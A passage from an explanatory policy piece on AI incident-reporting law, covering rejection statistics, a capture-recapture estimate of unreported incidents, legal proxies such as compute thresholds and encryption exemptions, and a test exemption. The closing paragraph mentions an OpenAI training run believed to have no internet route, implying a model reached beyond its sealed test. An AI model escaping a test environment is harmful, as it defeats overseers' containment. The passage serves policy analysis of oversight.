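The agency should publish how many reports it received, how many it rejected and which element each rejected report failed. If 150 of 200 rejected reports failed because nobody was injured, the rule has a scope exclusion, and the legislature can decide whether to keep it. If the failures are spread over several elements, mostly for lack of evidence, the problem is probably compounding loss.

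Counts of reports can't show how many incidents went unreported, but a method that biologists use to count fish gives a rough estimate. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, outside researchers and journalists find 20, and 10 appear on both lists. Developers reported half of what outsiders found, so if the two lists are independent, the 40 reports are about half of all incidents:

estimated total = (40 × 20) / 10 = 80

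Conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, so the true total is probably higher.

Regular review is also the main defence against a *legal proxy* that no longer serves its purpose. A legal proxy is an easily checked fact that stands in for what the law is meant to address. Some American states did not require companies to report stolen data if it was encrypted, on the assumption that thieves could not read it. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari (2023), who found that companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Complaints are an indirect measure of harm, but the result suggests that the exemption had been hiding real losses.

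A proxy can also fail without anyone exploiting it. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. It will then fall well below California's threshold but be just as dangerous. Once companies know where a threshold lies, they may design models to stay just under it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed more generally in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government relies on it for control.

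The redrafted list's exemption for tests is also a proxy, based on the assumption that nothing that happens inside a sealed test can hurt anyone outside. But OpenAI believed that its September training run had no route to the live internet. The exemption should therefore depend on what the model actually reached, not on what the developer believed when the test began.
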